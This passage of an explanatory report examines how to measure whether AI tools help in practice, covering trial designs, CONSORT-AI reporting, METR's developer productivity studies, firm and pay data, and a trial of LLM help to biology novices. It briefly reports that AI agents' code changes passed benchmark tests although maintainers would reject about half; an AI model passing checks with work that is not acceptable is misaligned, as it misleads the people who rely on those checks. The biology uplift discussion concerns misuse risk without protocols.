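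Even with an extra group, the model's contribution is hard to detect because it is smaller than the effect of the whole package. Judging by its confidence interval, the Tennessee trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.10 SD. If Khanmigo accounted for half of the measured gain of 0.06 SD, detecting its share would require groups about 11 times as large. A third group of ordinary size would therefore probably have been inconclusive, though it could have ruled out a large contribution from the AI.

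### Stepped wedge or parallel trial

In a parallel cluster trial, half of the clusters have the tool throughout and half do not. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, argue that this design is usually a better choice than a stepped wedge when it is feasible. Both groups go through the same months, so researchers don't have to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. In a stepped wedge, they have to separate the two, and they often assume that outcomes would have followed the same trend in every cluster. That assumption is doubtful for SCREEN's wards during the pandemic.

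A stepped wedge makes sense when the only realistic alternative is no randomized trial. For example, a health system may already have decided to install an alert everywhere, and its managers may agree to randomize the order but not to leave anyone out. A stepped wedge also makes sense when trainers can prepare only one or two wards at a time. If they can prepare more, a parallel trial can start in batches. Managers who want the tool may also accept a waitlist, in which the comparison wards get it after the trial if it has proved effective. Hemming and Taljaard suggest that researchers explain these alternatives before concluding that hospitals will join only a stepped wedge.

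Statistical power is sometimes the strongest reason to use a stepped wedge. With ρ at 0.01, a parallel trial in SCREEN's 45 wards could never have had an effective sample of more than 4,500. It needed about 19,000, which would have taken at least 190 wards. The planners estimated ρ at 0.22, which would give a parallel trial far less power. A stepped wedge avoids this limit by also comparing each ward with itself. A parallel trial can gain some of the same advantage by adjusting for each ward's earlier death rate, which Rutterford and colleagues describe as arguably the most effective way to reduce ρ.

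In a stepped wedge trial, clusters switch in only one direction, from control to intervention (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019, *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*). If an alert needs little training, hospitals can instead switch it on and off at random in each ward. This still compares each ward with itself, but use of the alert is no longer tied to later dates.

### Objections to trials of AI

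Models change faster than researchers can publish. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". The trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks, but more than ten months then passed before the journal accepted the paper. Faster reporting would remove much of the delay, and a clinic network that has randomized its staff once can do so again for the next model.

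Many of a trial's findings also don't depend on the model's version. A better model won't by itself change whether clinicians act on advice or how well patients do without it. The objection is strongest when a tool failed because its answers were wrong, since a null result for that tool is weak evidence about a successor that gets them right.

A second objection is that results from one place may not apply in another. The Kenyan clinics were urban, private and unusually well supervised. This limits what a trial can show, but it limits accuracy figures at least as much, as buyers of Epic's first sepsis model discovered. A trial at several sites can estimate how much the effect varies between them. In Kenya, the standard deviation of the effect between clinics was 0.22 on the logarithmic scale, meaning that a clinic's odds ratio typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.25.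 The interval for the standard deviation ran from 0.01 to 0.67, or from almost no variation to a factor of nearly two, so 16 clinics were too few to tell whether the tool worked better in some than in others.

Some people also think it unethical to withhold a promising tool. Hemming and Taljaard reply that it is fair to give a tool to only some people if experts are uncertain whether it helps, and that everyone should have it immediately if it is known to work. They reject the idea that a stepped wedge trial is kinder than a parallel trial, because a stepped wedge also makes many people wait.

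The effects of AI tools are uncertain. Several that scored well on tests have shown no benefit, and SCREEN's alert may have increased bowel infections. A trial can also limit the risk while it runs. In Kenya, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

Hidden alerts are a harder case, because the software has recorded a danger to a specific patient and nobody sees it. Those patients are no worse off than they would be in a hospital without the tool, but that may not satisfy their families. A trial could show the most extreme alerts to clinicians in every group, but it could not measure the tool's effect on the patients with the most to gain.

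### What CONSORT-AI asks trials to report

CONSORT is a checklist of what a report of a randomized trial should contain. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) added 14 items for AI. They chose the items through two rounds of surveys and a vote by 31 experts. Researchers should report which version of the model they used and whether it changed during the trial. They should describe how the model received its data, how they handled missing or poor data, and what skills users needed. They should also explain what the model's output was and how it contributed to decisions, analyse the model's errors or justify not doing so, and state whether others can access the model.

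These details help readers work out where an effect was lost. If a report doesn't describe how staff used the output, a null result could mean that the advice was wrong or that nobody read it. The report on the Kenyan trial followed the checklist. It gives the model's version, settings and full instructions, and discloses that a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI.

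*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials published after the reporting checklist for AI trials appeared. The median trial reported 90% of the checklist's items, but many left out the model's version, whether others could access the model, or a reference to the trial's protocol. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether the trial tested the product it is about to buy. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required the checklist.

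Liu and colleagues excluded systems that keep learning after deployment from their checklist, because in 2020 they knew of no actual examples in healthcare. The checklist also covers only how trials are reported, so a trial can satisfy every item and still be too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, or lack the comparison group needed to measure what the AI added.

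## What this implies for claims that frontier AI is useful

Someone who calls an AI model useful may mean that it can do a task, that people do the task better with its help, or that an organization or population ends up better off. These claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that people often use |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Finished work that meets the standard of whoever will use it | Scores on items that software can mark |
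| People do the task better with the model | A randomized comparison, with and without the model, on tasks chosen beforehand | Users' own estimates of the time they save |
| An organization or population is better off | Outcomes such as deaths, profits or earnings, compared with what would have happened otherwise | Numbers of users, or the volume of work produced |

### Work that passes a test and work that people accept

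METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. All had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*. A developer could probably fix many of these rejected changes after a round of comments, so the agents may still be useful to someone working alongside them.

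The newest models can also fall short of a workplace's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its own index of AI capabilities. The test is demanding, and a draft that fails it may still save an employee hours.

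A quick look at an AI tool's work may not be enough to judge it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares models with a human on a client's request to redesign a bathroom. Newer models drew more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and Claude Fable 5 did best among them. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the finished room, but it made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

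### Developers who were slower and thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI assistance for programmers, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

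Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took about two hours each, including any revisions after other developers reviewed the work.

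The developers defined the tasks beforehand, so AI could not change what the trial counted. Some earlier field studies found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise those numbers by writing longer code or splitting one change into several, even if no more work gets done.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

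The slowdown is less certain than the developers' error, because the interval only just excludes zero effect, while a true saving of 20% would be far outside it. The developers recorded their own working times, but people who believe a tool is helping them are more likely to under-report the time they spend with it, which would have hidden a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warn that the result does not show that AI is useless in other kinds of work, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers. The result is now historical, since it concerns early-2025 tools. The finding about self-reports may well hold for later tools too, because people still cannot observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

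### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates alongside the original result:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later study, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
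| Later study, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

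In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. This cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps most from the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%, however carefully they randomize the rest.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. That conclusion assumes developers can roughly tell which tasks AI speeds up. Developers in the first trial badly misjudged the average effect, but recognizing a task that AI finishes in minutes may be easier than estimating a small average time saving.

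The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they could not easily say how long each had taken.

One way around this reluctance is to give everyone AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could withhold tasks they disliked. But the pilot can't show how much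 either model helps compared with working without AI, and the task suited AI well because its result could be measured by timing the program.

### From faster workers to firms and pay

Even when AI makes people faster, the value of their work may rise by less. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. AI may lead people to spend time on unimportant tasks because they have become easy. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project barely needs it.

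The figures for value may also be too high. Seven respondents put the gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

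The clearest evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The confidence intervals excluded changes larger than 1%, whereas those in most trials of hospital and school tools were too wide to rule out a large effect. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common. Pay also isn't a measure of output, since employers may keep the benefit of faster work, or workers may use the saved time for something else.

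Evidence on firms is more favourable but less certain. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12,000 European firms and estimates that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with no sign of job losses in the short run. Productive firms tend to adopt new technology earlier, so the researchers used adoption among similar US firms to separate AI's effect from that tendency. This method works only if such firms were not becoming more productive for other reasons. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Both results can be right, because executives might not notice a gain of a few per cent among the other changes in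 a business.

One would expect the largest gains at AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers there produce more than twice as much with coding agents, even though coding is only part of their job. His calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, an assumption Becker and colleagues had tried to avoid. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

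METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

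The share that AI deserves is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling effective labour alone would make progress about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), while doubling both labour and computing power would make it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this extra computing reduces AI's share to less than half. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers more productive, that computing is part of AI's total effect at Anthropic. A laboratory that could not afford it should expect a smaller gain.

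### Outputs that are themselves the result

The tools in most of the trials so far gave advice that someone had to notice, believe and act on. Frontier models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When a model does the whole job, there are no longer any steps at which people can ignore advice, as clinicians and students did, so a null result from a trial of on-screen advice is poor evidence about a model that works alone.

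These abilities are still growing. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

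In some work, the output is what people wanted. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program checks every step of such a proof. If it accepts the proof, the property holds, whether or not anyone trusts the model or understands its reasoning. The same is true of a machine-checked proof of an open problem in mathematics.

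However, a proof shows only that a program has the property someone wrote down. One proof in the project shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Whether attackers then break into fewer computers depends on how many successful attacks exploit errors of that kind.

Rewrites of large programs come close to this case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

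That estimate is a guess about what would have happened without AI, like the developers' guesses in the 2025 trial. Those guesses were wrong by about 40 percentage points, which is much smaller than the effect implied here, a project completed three to seven times as fast with fewer people. An effect that large can be convincing without a control group. It still doesn't show how often such projects succeed, since engineers are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked. A new version also benefits users only if it runs faster, fails less often or is easier to improve.

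Researchers can measure outcomes directly for driverless cars by counting crashes. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). Nobody randomly assigned trips to software or to people, so the result depends on how well Waymo matched the roads and conditions. But poor matching could explain the whole difference only if the human comparison overstated the risk on Waymo's routes more than fivefold. The effect on a city's injuries also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, because a driverless trip probably makes the streets safer if it replaces a drive but may not if it replaces a bus ride.

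### Obstacles that a better model leaves in place

The older null results remain relevant where the model's accuracy was not the obstacle. A better model would not by itself provide money for tutors in Wisconsin or lead Kenyan clinical officers to follow AI Consult's warnings, and it could add little to a good map of past crime.

More capable models could still help with some of these problems. Clinicians may pay more attention to a tool once they find it is nearly always right, and a model that gives fewer warnings is harder to ignore. These effects are plausible, but they depend on how people respond, which benchmark scores do not measure.

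An organization could also let the software act without waiting for staff. A hospital might, for example, let a sepsis model order antibiotics. But staff who ignore an alert are sometimes right. At the thresholds that Wong and colleagues tested for Epic's second model, a hospital that ordered antibiotics for every flagged patient would treat roughly four to eight people for each one with sepsis. Ignored alerts would no longer be a problem, but overtreatment would be, and only a new trial could show whether patients were better off.

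Autonomy can also move the human work to a later step. An agent can write code for hours without help, but if maintainers would reject half of the changes that pass its tests, someone has to review those changes to find the bad ones. When agents produce more code than people can review, reviewing limits how much of it reaches users. This is less of a problem when software can check the work, as with formal proofs, than when checking requires judgement. Schools and clinics have few tasks that software can check so completely.

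### Proposals to measure usefulness and impact

Several groups have proposed evaluations that come closer to what happens in use. The most ambitious, by Mondal and Bhardwaj, defines utility as a change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of measures of the person's capability, such as how well they make decisions or how much they remember, and the subtraction applies to each. Evaluators would first decide whose goals matter, then choose measures, state how the tool is supposed to change them, and follow users over time. In a hypothetical case, a vendor reports that its coding assistant passes 89% of tests and speeds up work by 32%. Mondal and Bhardwaj would report separate results for senior engineers, junior engineers, security staff, managers and the people who use the finished software. The results could show, for example, that junior engineers were finishing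 more work but learning less.

The definition concerns outcomes for people, but the subtraction has the weakness of any before-and-after comparison. Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow a comparison with what the user could do unassisted at the same time. This is a better measure of immediate help, but measuring lasting effects still requires a comparison group. To make their method practical, they also propose simulated users and proxy measures, which bring back the original problem that good scores may not reflect outcomes for real people. In the study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people would do.

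*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Another LLM used 809 measures to judge whether each model had behaved in ways that experts consider good for people. Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. When human experts reviewed some of the conversations, their majority view matched the LLM's verdict in 83.3% of cases.

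That agreement shows that the judge can recognize the behaviour fairly well, but no real user took part, so it doesn't show that the behaviour improves anyone's life. For example, ImpactBench counts it as beneficial to guide a student's reasoning instead of supplying the answer. Khanmigo and the hint-giving tutor in Turkey were built to do this, but their trials did not show that it helped students learn more. The benchmark may still be useful for detecting harmful behaviour before release, because waiting for a trial to reveal the harm would mean letting people get hurt.

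Rajkomar and colleagues propose, more modestly, that every health benchmark come with a breakdown of the kinds of questions it contains, much as a trial's published results include a description of who took part. In the six benchmarks they studied, only 73 of 18,707 questions concerned suicidal thoughts, and nine of those were in the newer benchmarks built around conversations and data from wearable devices. A developer who knew this would not treat a high score as evidence that a chatbot responds well to someone having suicidal thoughts.

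All three proposals would improve on a single accuracy score, but ImpactBench and the reporting of benchmark contents are still proxies for outcomes, and Mondal and Bhardwaj's method measures outcomes only when evaluators follow real people. To test a proxy, researchers would need several tools with both a score and a trial result, so that they could check whether the tools with higher scores had larger effects. A benchmark that passed this check could replace some trials of similar tools, at least until models or users changed.

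### Why a null result doesn't show that a model is weak or safe

A trial of people using an AI model measures the model and its users together. In the 2024 diagnosis trial, the scores of the doctors who used GPT-4 understated the model's own ability.

The distinction between test scores and outcomes matters most when the worry is misuse. By early 2025, some models were outperforming specialists on biology benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. To find out whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use LLMs or only the internet while attempting basic molecular biology tasks over eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks.

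Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if LLMs roughly tripled the success rate, to about 22%. A later analysis pooled results across tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The novices with LLMs also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. These results are compatible with either no benefit or a considerable one.

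Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, points out in a note published by METR (2026) that participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. In the months after a trial ends, people can learn to use the same model better and build tools around it. The trial also tested only novices, so it doesn't measure how much the same models would help a team of experts, or what a model could do if it did more of the work itself.

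Averages are also a poor guide to safety. An average effect near zero is disappointing for a clinic network, which benefits if patients do better on the whole, but a few unusually skilled or persistent users could do great harm with a tool even if it made no difference to most people. Ruling out such misuse takes far stronger evidence than an average that is not significantly different from zero.

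The biology trial was still informative. Its result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and some lowered their estimates of the current risk. It is reasonable to conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies can run on every new model. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as it costs to build some biology benchmarks, and he expects adding another model to a trial would be fairly simple. Between trials, a company would have to rely on its benchmarks and be ready to tighten its safeguards if the next trial found a danger, which it could not do for a model that people had already downloaded.
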